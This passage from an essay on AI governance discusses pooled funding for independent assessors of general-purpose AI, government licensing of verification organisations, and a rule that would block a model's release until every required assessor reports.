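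Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, had already proposed such a pool. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they considered. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. This would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work. But one body would choose every assessor, so the rules for appointing its members would need as much care as those for appointing the WTO's judges.

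A fund cannot force a company to open its records, so some proposals involve the law. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants the government to license independent verification organisations and authorise them to test whether developers meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes this idea. California's governor has signed two related bills, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both.

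Licensing would help establish who is qualified to give a verdict, but a developer could still gain by withholding evidence if a missing verdict had no effect on release. Tor's votes showed that a missing vote on a permission should count as a no if the aim is to prevent false passes. The equivalent rule for AI would bar a company from releasing a model until every required assessor had reported and confirmed that it had enough access. Denying access would then delay the company's own product. An assessor could also delay a safe model by refusing to report, so the rule would need deadlines and qualified substitutes.
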